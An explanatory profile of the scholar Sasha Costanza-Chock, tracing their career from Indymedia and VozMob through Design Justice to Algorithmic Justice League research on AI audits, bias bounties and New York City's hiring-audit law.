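# Sasha Costanza-Chock: career and work on design justice and AI accountability

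## Who is Sasha Costanza-Chock, and what posts have they held?

Sasha Costanza-Chock is a US media scholar and designer who leads research at One Project, a nonprofit that promotes economic democracy. They are best known for *Design Justice* (2020), a book about an approach to design that considers who benefits and who is burdened, and in which the people most affected lead the work. Later, at the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, they studied the people who audit automated systems for harm. More recently they have argued for an AI commons, meaning AI data, models and infrastructure governed by communities or the public rather than by a few large firms.

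Costanza-Chock uses the pronouns "they" and "she". In *Sasha Costanza-Chock*, a profile by the designer Erin Malone, they describe all of their scholarship as drawing on their years inside social movements and their experience as a trans person. Both of their graduate degrees are from schools of communication, and they came to AI late, through media activism and design.

### Education and early work

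Costanza-Chock earned an A.B. at Harvard, where they did some cultural studies, but learned most of their technical skills elsewhere. In the late 1990s they joined Indymedia, a network of volunteer news sites that grew out of the Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization. According to a 2011 profile by MIT Comparative Media Studies, they worked on music and video for documentaries about the protests and travelled through Latin America helping activists set up local centres, often bringing donated cameras and computers from the US. They told the anthropologist Mary Gray on Microsoft Research's podcast *Just Tech* (2022) that they had learned to code, built websites and managed open-source software projects before reading much about the history of design.

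In 2001 Costanza-Chock began a master's degree at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School. While presenting a paper at a conference, they met Robert McChesney, a scholar and campaigner for media reform, who invited them to join Free Press, then a new organisation working on media policy. They became its coordinator for global media policy. Free Press focused mainly on the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of broadcasting and telecoms. Costanza-Chock pushed it to take up international bodies too, including the World Intellectual Property Organization, where the most powerful countries wanted stricter copyright and patent rules. They held this job well over a decade before they published anything on AI.

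In 2005 they followed their mentor, Larry Gross, from the Annenberg School at Pennsylvania to the one at the University of Southern California (USC). USC had just hired Manuel Castells, a leading theorist of the information society, and Costanza-Chock wanted to learn from him. They also wanted a change from international activism, and spent much of their time in Los Angeles working with local groups of garment workers and day labourers. Their dissertation for a Ph.D. in communication, *Se Ve, Se Siente: Transmedia Mobilization in the Los Angeles Immigrant Rights Movement*, came out of that setting and is dated August 2010. The Spanish, roughly "you can see it, you can feel it", comes from a protest chant.

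Costanza-Chock then held a postdoctoral post at USC and a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society (later the Berkman Klein Center). Malone also records a Knight Media Policy Fellowship at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank.

### MIT

MIT hired Costanza-Chock as assistant professor of civic media, the study of the media people use to take part in public life. Whitacre announced in *Dr. Sasha Costanza-Chock, civic media specialist, joins CMS faculty* that they would teach in the Comparative Media Studies programme (later Comparative Media Studies/Writing) from the autumn of 2011. They also became one of three principal investigators of MIT's Center for Civic Media, alongside Ethan Zuckerman and Mitchel Resnick. The centre built tools for communities and studied how people used them, work Costanza-Chock had already been doing for ten years.

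Costanza-Chock did much of their teaching in a studio course they named the Codesign Studio, which paired students with community organisations. They told Gray they had wanted a word that would describe the approach, be palatable to the administration and not scare people off. They have since grown wary of the term "codesign" because design firms also use it for brief workshops that mostly benefit the firm.

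Their first book, on media in the immigrant rights movement, came out in 2014. They were still an assistant professor that November, when Zuckerman's *Sasha Costanza Chock on Immigrant Rights and Transmedia Organizing* (2014) summarized a talk they gave to the department. By the autumn of 2018 they were an associate professor, the title MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing used when congratulating them on an essay about AI and design justice. MIT's annual report for 2018–19, *Comparative Media Studies/Writing Section*, gives a fuller title, Mitsui Career Development Associate Professor.

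By then, Costanza-Chock was receiving speaking invitations from well outside media studies. *Sasha Costanza-Chock's Blog* (2019) lists keynotes between May 2018 and November 2019 at a conference on data and social justice in Cardiff, a design symposium in Porto and a smart-cities trade congress in Barcelona.

At a ceremony on 13 May 2019, MIT gave them the John S.W. Kellett '47 Award, which recognises service to the university community rather than research. When one of its own staff won in a later year, MIT D-Lab described the criterion as an outstanding or long-standing effort to make people, including lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, feel welcome at the university. Committees choose the winners of this and some thirty other awards, and in 2019 they had more than 500 nominations to consider, according to Tse-Harlow's *MIT celebrates a year of excellence at the 2019 Awards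 Convocation* (2019).

The professorship ended a year later. At MIT, an associate professor may not yet have tenure, a permanent academic appointment, and one who fails to get it normally has to leave the faculty. In the 2019–20 report of MIT's *Comparative Media Studies/Writing Section*, the department's head, Eric Klopfer, wrote that Costanza-Chock's "tenure case was unsuccessful", without giving a reason. In the same academic year, *Design Justice* came out, in March 2020, and the department wound down the Center for Civic Media. MIT's account does not connect these events to the tenure decision.

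They stayed at the university as a research scientist, a post off the tenure track, with a joint appointment at the MIT Media Lab and the Department of Urban Studies and Planning from 1 July 2020. The announcement, MIT Media Lab's *Sasha Costanza-Chock joins the Media Lab and Department of Urban Studies + Planning*, does not mention tenure and emphasises how long they had already worked with both. They had been an affiliate of the planning department's Community Innovators Lab, for instance, and of the new Data + Feminism Lab under Catherine D'Ignazio. Formally, they belonged to the Media Lab's Opera of the Future group, led by the composer Tod Machover. Machover was also academic head of the Media Lab's degree programme, which was one half of the joint appointment, and this would explain why a scholar of social movements was placed in his group.

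The research post had probably ended by April 2022, when Gray introduced Costanza-Chock on the podcast without an MIT title. In that conversation, Costanza-Chock called MIT "a very alienating place in a lot of ways". They also credited a small group of critical scholars there with drawing them into feminist studies of science and technology, which shaped the second book.

### The Algorithmic Justice League

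By the summer of 2020 Costanza-Chock was also a senior research fellow at the Algorithmic Justice League. Joy Buolamwini founded the League after face-analysis software had trouble detecting her face when she was a graduate student at MIT, and she had to wear a white mask to finish a project. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, she went on to write *Gender Shades*, which found large gaps in accuracy by gender and skin type in commercial products from companies including IBM and Microsoft. The League uses both research and art, such as Buolamwini's spoken-word poem on face recognition, to press companies and governments. In *Our Mission*, it commits itself to accountability that goes beyond industry self-regulation. This commitment helps explain why a group that began with face recognition would want to know who audits AI systems and what happens to the auditors' findings.

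Buolamwini and Costanza-Chock had a tie through MIT as well. Malone writes that Costanza-Chock supervised Buolamwini's doctoral dissertation.

The fellowship led to a senior job, and by 2022 Costanza-Chock was the League's director of research and design. Gray's introduction and USENIX's conference biography, *Sasha Costanza-Chock*, both give this title. During this period they led the League's research on audits and the reporting of harm. The League now lists them as director of research emeritus, so they have since stepped down, but it gives no date for the change.

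### Northeastern University and One Project

Costanza-Chock's next university post was as an associate professor in the College of Arts, Media and Design at Northeastern University in Boston. The Social Science Research Council's *Sasha Costanza-Chock* describes a joint appointment in the departments of Communication Studies and Design, and the Berkman Klein Center adds that the post was tenured. Northeastern thus granted the tenure that MIT had withheld, probably within a few years, since Gray did not mention Northeastern in April 2022.

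Costanza-Chock's jobs at Northeastern and One Project overlapped. Both of those biographies list the two jobs, with Costanza-Chock as head (or, in one of them, director) of "research and sensemaking" at One Project. The start date there is uncertain too. The file name of the portrait on the Berkman Klein page includes "OneProject" and a string of digits that reads as 21 September 2022. If the photographer took it for One Project, the connection goes back at least to that autumn.

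Costanza-Chock has probably left Northeastern, and One Project is probably now their main post. Their speaker biography for Socialism 2026, a political conference, lists them as head of research and sensemaking at One Project and a faculty associate at Berkman Klein, with no post at Northeastern. Berkman Klein still lists the tenured professorship at Northeastern. The conference biography is the better guide, partly because it is newer and partly because universities are slow to update such pages. The clearest example is MIT Media Lab's *Sasha Costanza-Chock*, which has the heading "Former Research Scientist" above text that still describes them as working there. However, a short biography like the conference's can leave out a job.

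One Project says it builds "the infrastructure for economic democracy", by which it means giving communities a real say in the economic decisions that affect them. It develops software, mainly a platform named Common, where members of an organisation or residents of a town can decide together how to spend money. It also makes grants to other groups and publishes research and stories in support of economic democracy. Costanza-Chock's job is closest to the publishing work. One Project includes AI among the things people might govern democratically, and its home page opens with a call for this.

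One Project's own platform, Common, has had about 450 participants, in six regions and four languages, who have allocated a little over $550,000. One Project also advertises more than $10 billion in "community-controlled capital" and 505 million people "engaged in economic democracy", which are totals for the groups it funds. It plans a pooled fund of $100 million, about 180 times what the platform has handled so far, that funders and leaders in the field would direct through Common.

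### Roles alongside the jobs

Costanza-Chock has stayed affiliated with Berkman Klein while changing employers. They were a fellow there while a postdoc at USC. In MediaBerkman's *Sasha Costanza-Chock on Transmedia Mobilization* (2011), recorded that March, the centre introduced them as an MIT professor, months before they taught a class at MIT. re:publica's *Sasha Costanza-Chock*, a biography for a Berlin conference, still lists them as a fellow in 2012. They later became a faculty associate. MIT CoLab's *Sasha Costanza-Chock* shows that they held this title alongside the MIT professorship, and they kept it during their posts at the Algorithmic Justice League, Northeastern and One Project.

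Costanza-Chock has also held roles in activist organisations. They were coordinating a track of the Allied Media Conference by 2012, and by 2020 they sat on the board of Allied Media Projects, the Detroit nonprofit that runs the conference and supports media-making for social change. They also co-founded Research Action Design, which does research and design work with community organisations. Research Action Design and New America's Open Technology Institute led *#MoreThanCode* (2018), a study of 188 people who work with technology for social ends. Costanza-Chock's academic and movement work often overlapped, as it did on this project. They co-authored the report and helped coordinate the project for two years while a professor at MIT, which counted the report among their publications.

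The Design Justice Network also began at the Allied Media Conference. At a workshop there in June 2015, which Costanza-Chock describes in *Design Justice*, thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers drafted principles for design that would not reproduce existing inequalities. Costanza-Chock is a co-founder of the network that formed around those principles and still sits on its steering committee. They told Gray that the term "design justice" came out of the network, and that their own part was to chronicle the community that uses it.

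## How did work with social movements lead to design justice?

Costanza-Chock came to design through activism, because the people a movement was for often had no way to publish anything. Indymedia had dealt with this by letting anyone post to its news sites. But the immigrants Costanza-Chock worked with in Los Angeles later in the 2000s mostly had no computer to post from, so someone would have to build a tool that worked with what they did have.

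### VozMob

The tool was VozMob, short for Voces Móviles or Mobile Voices, which let low-wage immigrants publish stories from ordinary mobile phones. USC's Annenberg School built it with the Institute of Popular Education of Southern California (IDEPSCA), a nonprofit that runs centres where day labourers and household workers look for jobs. *Mobile Voices* (Añorve, Bar et al., 2010) described how the project worked. Its thirteen authors included Costanza-Chock and five of the workers.

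In the spring of 2008 the team surveyed 58 workers at five day labourer centres. Of these, 78% owned a mobile phone, but only 23% owned a computer and half had never used a computer. Many workers took photos but did not know how to move them off the phone, so they deleted them when the memory filled up. The team therefore designed for cheap prepaid phones and ruled out anything that needed a smartphone and a data plan.

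To publish, a worker took a photo or recorded audio or video, added a description, and sent it as a multimedia message. A customised version of Drupal, free software for running websites, posted the message to the project's site. The software also masked identifying information that phone companies insert and gave contributors random usernames unless they chose their own. Workers tested the system and suggested features at weekly workshops. Cost was still a problem, since only four of the people surveyed knew for sure that their plan included even text messages. One regular contributor, María de Lourdes González Reyes, had refused on principle to buy a mobile phone before the project gave her one.

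A board of two workers, two IDEPSCA staff and two people from USC had the final say on budgets, grant applications and new research, and no group had a majority. The team admitted that the board needed strengthening and that sharing power was a daily struggle, partly because universities reward papers with a single or lead author and most academic funders want a named principal investigator. VozMob later won a United Nations information technology award. François Bar, a USC scholar on the team, told USC Annenberg that the award recognised the value of designing with the workers from the start (*Mobile Voices wins UN information technology award*).

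### Transmedia organizing

Costanza-Chock's first book, *Out of the Shadows, Into the Streets!* (2014), covers the wider immigrant rights movement to which many VozMob contributors belonged. Costanza-Chock drew on forty formal interviews, more than a hundred media workshops and their own part in the protests, and promised half the royalties to VozMob. The organisers they interviewed used social media mainly to extend relationships formed face to face, and also used radio, newspapers, flyers and film. At the time, commentators were crediting Facebook and Twitter with uprisings around the world, while the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that social media could not create the strong ties that movements depend on. Costanza-Chock thought both sides paid too much attention to the newest technology.

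Costanza-Chock calls this practice "transmedia organizing", adapting a term from the entertainment business. The media scholar Henry Jenkins defined transmedia storytelling as a company spreading one fiction across films, games, comics and other media. *On Transmedia and Transformative Media Organizing*, an interview by Jenkins (2015), reprints Costanza-Chock's definition. Under that definition, a movement practices transmedia organizing when it tells a story of social change across several media, involves its participants in making the media, and gives the audience something concrete to do. To do this well, it must also be accountable to the people it exists for.

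Their main case is the school walkouts of March 2006. The US House of Representatives had passed the Sensenbrenner bill, which would have made it a felony to be in the country without papers and a crime to shelter or help anyone who was. In the week after a huge march in Los Angeles, somewhere between 15,000 and 40,000 students in the city's school district left class to protest. They made their own flyers and shared them with friends on MySpace, then the most popular social network among young Americans. Some changed their display names to "nohr4437", after the bill's number.

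MySpace was only part of the reason for the student walkouts. HBO had just made *Walkout*, a film about the 1968 walkouts by Mexican American students in Los Angeles. It was shot in local high schools with hundreds of students as extras, so some of the protesters had already rehearsed a walkout. Student groups also held screenings before the broadcast. Established immigrant rights organisations mostly took up MySpace after the protests, and none of them set off another student mobilisation on that scale.

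The walkouts are good evidence that a movement's members can make its media and that no single website explains a protest. They cannot show that making media wins political victories, and Costanza-Chock wrote that they were unable to test that claim. The walkouts also show that students without devices can be left out of a movement's media. Most middle-school students had no mobile phone or digital camera, so police action against their walkouts went largely unrecorded.

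By 2013 professionals were running transmedia campaigns for immigration reform too. One of these campaigns was run by FWD.us, a group started by Mark Zuckerberg and other Silicon Valley executives. One of its main goals was more visas for highly skilled workers. Costanza-Chock judged that the best-funded campaigns were the least accountable to the movement. Two years later Costanza-Chock told Jenkins that they now preferred the phrase "transformative media organizing", which starts from an analysis of how race, class, gender, sexuality and disability are linked. Both this analysis and accountability to the people affected became central to design justice.

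### The Codesign Studio and #MoreThanCode

From 2012, Costanza-Chock taught a version of the VozMob method at MIT in the Codesign Studio. Codesign treats the people who will use a system as fellow designers, while conventional firms would bring them in as test users. It goes back to Scandinavian efforts in the 1960s and 1970s to involve workers as well as managers in designing workplace systems. Costanza-Chock later used the studio's projects as case studies for a chapter of *Design Justice* on teaching.

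For *#MoreThanCode* (2018), they and their partners asked a much larger group about such work. In the first phase, the coordinators used interviews and a literature review to choose partner organisations, according to the Tech for Social Justice Project's *A. Methodology*. All the partners then wrote the research questions, gathered the data and analysed it together. They interviewed 109 people and held 11 focus groups with 79 more, mostly in the US. The participants worked with technology in government, nonprofits, cooperatives and social movements, and many were not software developers.

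According to the Tech for Social Justice Project's *Executive Summary*, participants from every sector named community-led design as the model that worked best. They also reported that projects tended to fail when outsiders "parachuted" in or when a funder was infatuated with a new gadget. About half described experiences of racism, sexism or other discrimination in the field. Only 18 of the 96 people who filled in a worksheet on terminology identified with "public interest technology". Costanza-Chock told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the report's funders used this term for the field.

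The report made five main recommendations:

- Include the people a project is meant to serve from beginning to end, and set up concrete ways for them to hold it to account.
- Be explicit about values, and stop presenting technology as a cure-all.
- Publish data on the diversity of staff and leadership, with targets and deadlines.
- Hire for roles besides software developer, and support people who are self-taught.
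- Fund cooperatives, collectives and informal networks as well as start-ups and nonprofits.

This testimony comes from people who believe in the work. The team deliberately sought out groups that the tech industry often marginalises, so the figure of one half is not an estimate for the whole field, and the team said it could not make strong statistical claims. Participants also had no shared measure of success. But people in city government and in activist collectives have different reasons to like or dislike community involvement, so their agreement is some evidence. The slogan of the first recommendation, "Nothing about us without us", comes from the disability justice movement, and Costanza-Chock reused it as a chapter title in *Design Justice*.

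### The airport scanner

Costanza-Chock applied these ideas to AI in an essay, *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2018). The essay responded to "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto on the limits and possibilities of AI, and won the *Journal of Design and Science* essay competition. A month earlier, they had set out a working definition of design justice in a paper for a design research conference. *Design Justice* (2020) expands on both and opens with the same story as the essay.

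In June 2017 Costanza-Chock was flying home from the Allied Media Conference and went through a millimetre wave scanner, which maps the surface of a passenger's body. Before each scan the operator presses a blue button for male or a pink one for female. As Costanza-Chock explains it, the software compares the passenger's shape with a statistical norm for that sex and highlights any part that deviates too far. Costanza-Chock is nonbinary and trans, and the machine highlights their groin if the operator presses "female" and their chest if the operator presses "male". Either way an officer has to search them by hand, and the rules call for an officer of the same gender as the passenger. That day a male officer loudly volunteered and started towards them before a female colleague stopped him and asked Costanza-Chock what they preferred.

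The designers need not have meant any harm. They assumed that there are two kinds of body, and they or their colleagues built that assumption into the buttons, the data, the software's definition of a risk and the rule for the search. Most passengers never notice the assumption because it fits them. Costanza-Chock argues that inequality usually gets into technology this way, when designers picture a "normal" user, train software on skewed data and hear too little from the people for whom it fails. Costanza-Chock worried that developers were using the same approach to train AI in nearly every field.

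One traveller's experience shows how a default can produce a false alarm whichever option the operator picks, but not how often this happens to trans passengers or how much worse the machines are for them than for everyone else. For other groups, Costanza-Chock relies on other people's work, including ProPublica's reporting on searches of Black women's hair and the sociologist Simone Browne's research on travellers who wear head coverings.

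Adding more gender options to a menu does not necessarily help. In 2016 the dating app Tinder let users choose gender labels besides "man" and "woman", but these only changed what a profile displayed. The software that controlled who saw whom still used two categories.

### The matrix of domination

Costanza-Chock takes the book's theory largely from Black feminist scholars, including the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989. One of Crenshaw's examples was a case that Black women had brought against General Motors. The law had no category for discrimination against Black women specifically. The court found that the company did not discriminate against women, because it hired white women, and saw too little evidence that it discriminated against Black people, because it hired Black men.

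People checking software can easily make the same mistake. A system can have tolerable error rates for women overall and for Black people overall while failing Black women badly. Costanza-Chock therefore wanted audits to test combinations of groups, as *Gender Shades* had done for face analysis.

"Matrix of domination" is the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's term for the way race, class, gender and other systems of inequality interlock. In her account, nearly everyone benefits from some of these systems and is harmed by others. Costanza-Chock applies this to their own experience at the airport, where they expected an embarrassing search but, as a white US citizen with a job at MIT, did not fear detention or deportation.

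Collins also separates the personal, community and institutional levels at which people meet oppression. The scanner story is mostly about the personal level. As an institutional example, Costanza-Chock describes a US Department of Homeland Security plan for software that would use social media to predict who would be a "good" or "bad" immigrant. After protests, the department dropped the software and announced that it would pay 180 people to monitor the accounts by hand, at a cost of more than $100 million. The surveillance remained without the algorithm, so a critique limited to biased software would not have addressed it. Costanza-Chock made this point in remarks that the Berkman Klein Center (2019) published, saying that "design justice goes beyond fairness".

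### Who designs, and for whom

Each of the book's five chapters covers one aspect of design: the values designers build into things, who gets to design, the stories people tell about inventions, the places where design happens, and how people learn it. In each, Costanza-Chock examines who benefits and who bears the burdens.

Costanza-Chock cites figures showing that women held 26% of US tech jobs and that Black women held 3% of computer programming jobs, but they do not think more diverse hiring would be enough. Research they cite found that even diverse teams tend to picture a user from the dominant group unless someone specifies otherwise. This leads to what they call a spiral of exclusion, in which people whom a product does not suit use it less, so few of them are among the "real users" the company consults about the next version. Costanza-Chock also distrusts substitutes such as "user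 personas", invented characters who stand in for customers during design. They propose instead that the people most affected lead the design and own the results.

In the chapter on stories, Costanza-Chock cites developers who were there when Twitter began and who traced its demo design to TXTMob, a tool that activists made to keep ahead of the police during protests at the 2004 Republican convention in New York. Costanza-Chock contrasts their recollections with the usual account, in which Twitter began with a founder's flash of genius. Sandra Braman, who edited the series in which the book appeared, thought this chapter was the most original.

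The book also sets out the Design Justice Network's ten principles. Una Lee, Jenny Lee and Melissa Moore planned the 2015 workshop that produced the first draft, and the network revised it until 2018. By the time of the book, more than three hundred people and organisations had adopted the principles. Several concern power: designers should centre the voices of those directly affected, give a design's effect on the community priority over the designer's intentions, and act more as facilitators than as experts. Others call for sharing tools and knowledge, for results that communities control and can sustain, and for looking at what already works locally before designing something new.

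### Reception and objections

Designers and people in education took up the book quickly. UXPA's *An Introduction to Design Justice*, a review in a magazine for user-experience professionals, called it a "must-read". In *What is 'Design Justice'?* (2021), the research project Data Smart Schools saw it as useful for rethinking the data systems that schools install. Reviewers differed on the prose. In *Book Review*, Noel-Hirst (2023), a doctoral student at Queen Mary University of London, praised its "approachable writing". The blogger Terence Eden (2023), also in a piece titled *Book Review*, found little to disagree with but was frustrated at having to check the glossary more than once for words like "undocuqueer" and "heteropatriarchy". His complaint matters more for this book than for most academic books because the publisher made it free to download and its principles call for sharing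 design knowledge with communities, many of whose members would also need the glossary.

Before the book was published, one of the publisher's anonymous reviewers raised the more basic objection that Costanza-Chock claims to amplify what a movement knows, yet prescribes how design should be done as a single author. Costanza-Chock concedes the tension, gives the network all the credit for the key ideas, and takes responsibility for the errors. This response is fair about credit but weaker about authority, because one professor still chose which of the movement's ideas and examples to include. The VozMob chapter, which had thirteen authors and closed with reflections by workers, came closer to the book's ideal.

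Community-led design is hard to scale. VozMob needed weekly workshops, which few companies would hold for every product. Costanza-Chock accepts that projects of this kind remain small and cannot change the industry by themselves. They also explain why the market will not change it either. A company saves money by selling everyone the same design, so it will suit the most profitable customers even if its designers come from every background. The remedy would have to come from outside the market, and *#MoreThanCode* suggests that funders and city governments require a plan for community accountability before they pay for a project. Activists' inventions sometimes reach millions of people, as TXTMob's did through Twitter, but then a company owns them and the community no longer has the control that the work was meant to give it.

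Design justice is hardest to apply when the people affected disagree. If face recognition works badly for Black women, for example, some of them may want a version that works, while others may want nobody to build it because a more accurate system is also better at surveillance. Costanza-Chock writes that the right response is often to refuse to design a system at all. None of the ten principles gives a rule for choosing between the two, and Collins's view that every group's knowledge is partial supports listening to several groups but doesn't explain how to decide between them. *#MoreThanCode* proposes setting up community boards to oversee design projects, much as VozMob had done. A board can vote on such disagreements, but someone must first choose its members.

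## What did the research at the Algorithmic Justice League find about AI audits?

In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock wanted audits to test how software treats combinations of groups. At the Algorithmic Justice League, Costanza-Chock studied the auditors. With Joy Buolamwini, the League's founder, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a research fellow there, they reported in 2022 that most auditors could not get a company to commit to fixing the problems found in an audit, and that very few auditors published their results.

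### Types of audit

In an AI audit, or algorithmic audit, an auditor evaluates an automated system against stated criteria and reports the findings to the system's owner, a regulator or the public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), the main paper the three wrote together, classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited.

A company's own staff carry out first-party audits. They can usually see the code and the data, but the public rarely learns what they find. In one exception, news outlets reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

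In a second-party audit, a company hires a contractor to do the audit. ORCAA, a firm run by Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue's software for screening job candidates by reading its documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the company. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the final report behind a nondisclosure agreement.

Third-party auditors have no contract with the company they audit. For example, journalists at ProPublica analysed the scores that a company called Northpointe sold for predicting who would reoffend. They showed that Black defendants were wrongly flagged as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants were.

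Companies have a reason to present their audits as more independent than they are, because an audit by an outsider is more convincing. Pymetrics, another candidate-screening firm, funded an academic audit of its own software, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. When it marketed the result as a "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected in an open letter.

### What auditors said about their work

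A preprint of the paper also lists Emma Harvey and Martha Czernuszenko as authors. The team began with a field scan that identified 438 people at 189 organisations who did audits or whose work was relevant to them. They interviewed ten leading figures and then, in September and October 2021, ran an anonymous online survey that received 152 responses. Only 56 of the respondents had ever worked on an audit, and between 43 and 46 of them answered most of the questions about how they did it, so one auditor's answer changes a percentage by about two points.

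Roughly three-quarters of the auditors checked a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data, and a similar share checked the quality of its training data. Only about half checked whether people could report harm. Just 7% used a standard framework and set of tools, while most built their own. As a result, two products can both be called "audited" after quite different checks. For example, the pymetrics auditors examined the code and ran it on deliberately biased data, whereas ORCAA relied on documents and interviews.

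About 65% said they tested combinations of groups, as Costanza-Chock had urged. The team could not check this because so few auditors shared their work, and the interviews cast doubt on it. When asked about transgender and intersex people, Alex Vaughan, the chief science officer of pymetrics, replied that clients had no legal duty to test for groups that are "very, very small". Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, thought correcting an algorithm for combinations of groups might break discrimination law, since the law does not protect the combinations as such. Crenshaw had criticised the same gap in the law more than thirty years earlier.

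Disclosure was rare. When 43 auditors were asked in the survey for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several said that client agreements prevented them from sharing more, and O'Neil said that if she demanded disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me".

Asked who the best auditors were, survey respondents named people who publish. The team took this as a sign that openness does not reduce trust, but it is weak evidence because people can only judge audits they can read. The League had also advertised the survey in its own newsletter, and Buolamwini and Raji were among those named.

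Many companies refused to be audited. Some interviewees blamed lawyers, who they said would rather a company not know that its software discriminates than be held responsible for knowing. Companies that agreed to an audit often ignored the results. Of 43 auditors, 28 said they needed a commitment to fix problems within a set time but did not have one, and 80% had recommended changes that were never made.

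Outsiders also struggled to get access. No first-party auditor lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did, though the survey reached only 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors. A journalist who collected data from websites for audits said the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, was a constant worry.

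Audits fell furthest short of design justice in how they treated affected people. Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two linked to an audit that showed such involvement. Confidentiality may explain some of the gap. An internal auditor at a social media company offered another explanation. The auditor had seen many design workshops and "lots of sticky notes" but had never seen them lead to a change in a model, its code or its data.

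### The six recommendations

The paper recommended that lawmakers, regulators and companies:

- require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards;
- notify people when an algorithm is making decisions about them;
- make auditors disclose key findings, so that others can review them;
- take account of real-world harm, including through standard ways to report incidents;
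- involve the people most likely to be harmed directly in audits;
- evaluate auditors formally, and consider accrediting them.

Mandatory audits had the support of 95% of respondents, with 53% wanting them only for high-stakes systems and 42% wanting them for every system. Most respondents also wanted compulsory disclosure. Some wanted the full code, methods and results disclosed, and nearly as many wanted only the key metrics. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing firm called Parity, feared that without a definition "disingenuous businesses" would rush to sell empty audits. O'Neil feared that any legal definition would be too narrow.

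Accreditation was unpopular, and 75 respondents ranked it last among the possible regulations. The team still included it because many auditors distrusted their peers' work. But they warned that a badly designed scheme could shut out journalists and community groups, who do much of the third-party auditing.

The sample limits what these figures can show. Only 57 of the 152 replies came from people on the original list. The other 95 came after the team posted the survey on social media and in the League's newsletter, and people who follow an accountability campaign group probably favour regulation more than most auditors do. Ninety respondents were in the US, and the team did not systematically include people who do community-based audits. The finding on disclosure is more reliable than the opinion figures because it is based on whether auditors supplied a link.

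### Reporting harm

Costanza-Chock also led Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH), a project for people whom an AI system had already hurt. Its other leaders were Buolamwini and Camille François, who had previously investigated online disinformation. In one of the Algorithmic Justice League's examples, a teacher loses their job after an automated assessment tool gives them a low rating. The teacher may not know that the software was biased, and would find it hard to prove. The project planned to develop ways to report such cases and pass them to people who could help, such as journalists, lawyers or community organisers.

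In the audit survey, 35% of the auditors who answered were unfamiliar with harm reporting or left it out of their audits. One internal auditor said their company's existing reporting system did not get much use.

CRASH was originally called the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project, and its best-documented product is a January 2022 report on bounties. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* examines whether this method from computer security could help find social harms. Josh Kenway, a research fellow on the project, wrote it with François, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini. They reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners, including the heads of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others.

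In a typical security bounty, a company announces which of its systems outsiders may probe and what it will pay. A hacker who finds a flaw reports it, often through a platform like HackerOne. If the company or the platform confirms that the flaw is real and new, the hacker gets paid. Someone who reports a flaw the company already knows about usually gets nothing. Programmes differ in how much access they give, whether anyone may take part and whether hackers may publish what they find.

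Kenway and colleagues thought some of this would carry over to the study of algorithmic harm. Bounty platforms give their members training materials and tools, which people doing that work also needed. Security teams had also learned that a bounty is useful only if the company has staff and procedures for sorting reports and acting on them.

Other features of security bounties would carry over badly. They reward technical skill, but the people who best understand a harm may be tenants or patients with no training in computer science. The platforms depend on companies for their income, so they tend to side with the companies on whether a hacker may publish. Pay is also unreliable. For *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers and described them as gig workers who bear much of the risk. The League's report recommended fair pay, some guarantee of public disclosure and more protection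 for researchers who investigate a company without its consent.

### Twitter's contest, and what followed

The report's case study was a contest that Twitter held in 2021. Users had complained the year before that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces. Twitter studied the problem, partly retired the software and published the code. It then gave outsiders a week to find further harms (Twitter, 2021). It paid five winners a total of $7,000. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the top entry showed that the software favoured slim, young, light-skinned faces, and others showed that it was biased against people with white or grey hair and favoured English over Arabic script.

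The contest found harms that Twitter had not reported, but the League's researchers pointed out that it was a low-risk test because the software's flaws were already public. Twitter also gave nothing to the users who had first complained. Its scoring system awarded more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for harm to small groups such as trans people. The clients of pymetrics had neglected the same people because they had no legal duty to do otherwise.

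Bias bounties have not caught on. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found five programmes, all American, with prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000. They searched in late 2024 and only in English, so they may have missed some. Twitter was still the only company to have held one on its own AI system, and it had not held another. Some of the contests also strayed from the original idea. One asked entrants to build a model that labelled faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age.

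Most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even where the organisers required no coding, which fits the League's warning about technical skill. Companies have shown little interest, partly because the people a biased system harms are often not their customers, and few regulators penalise companies for the harm. A security flaw, by contrast, can lose a company its customers' money and trust. Bias can also be harder to fix, since a company may have to collect new data or withdraw the system.

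### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried out several of the paper's recommendations. Its Local Law 144 dates from 2021, before the paper, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it only in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Who Audits the Auditors?* described these as third-party audits, but by its own definition they are second-party audits, because the employer hires the auditor.

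The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply. The law also leaves out age and disability, which supports O'Neil's concern that the definition would be too narrow.

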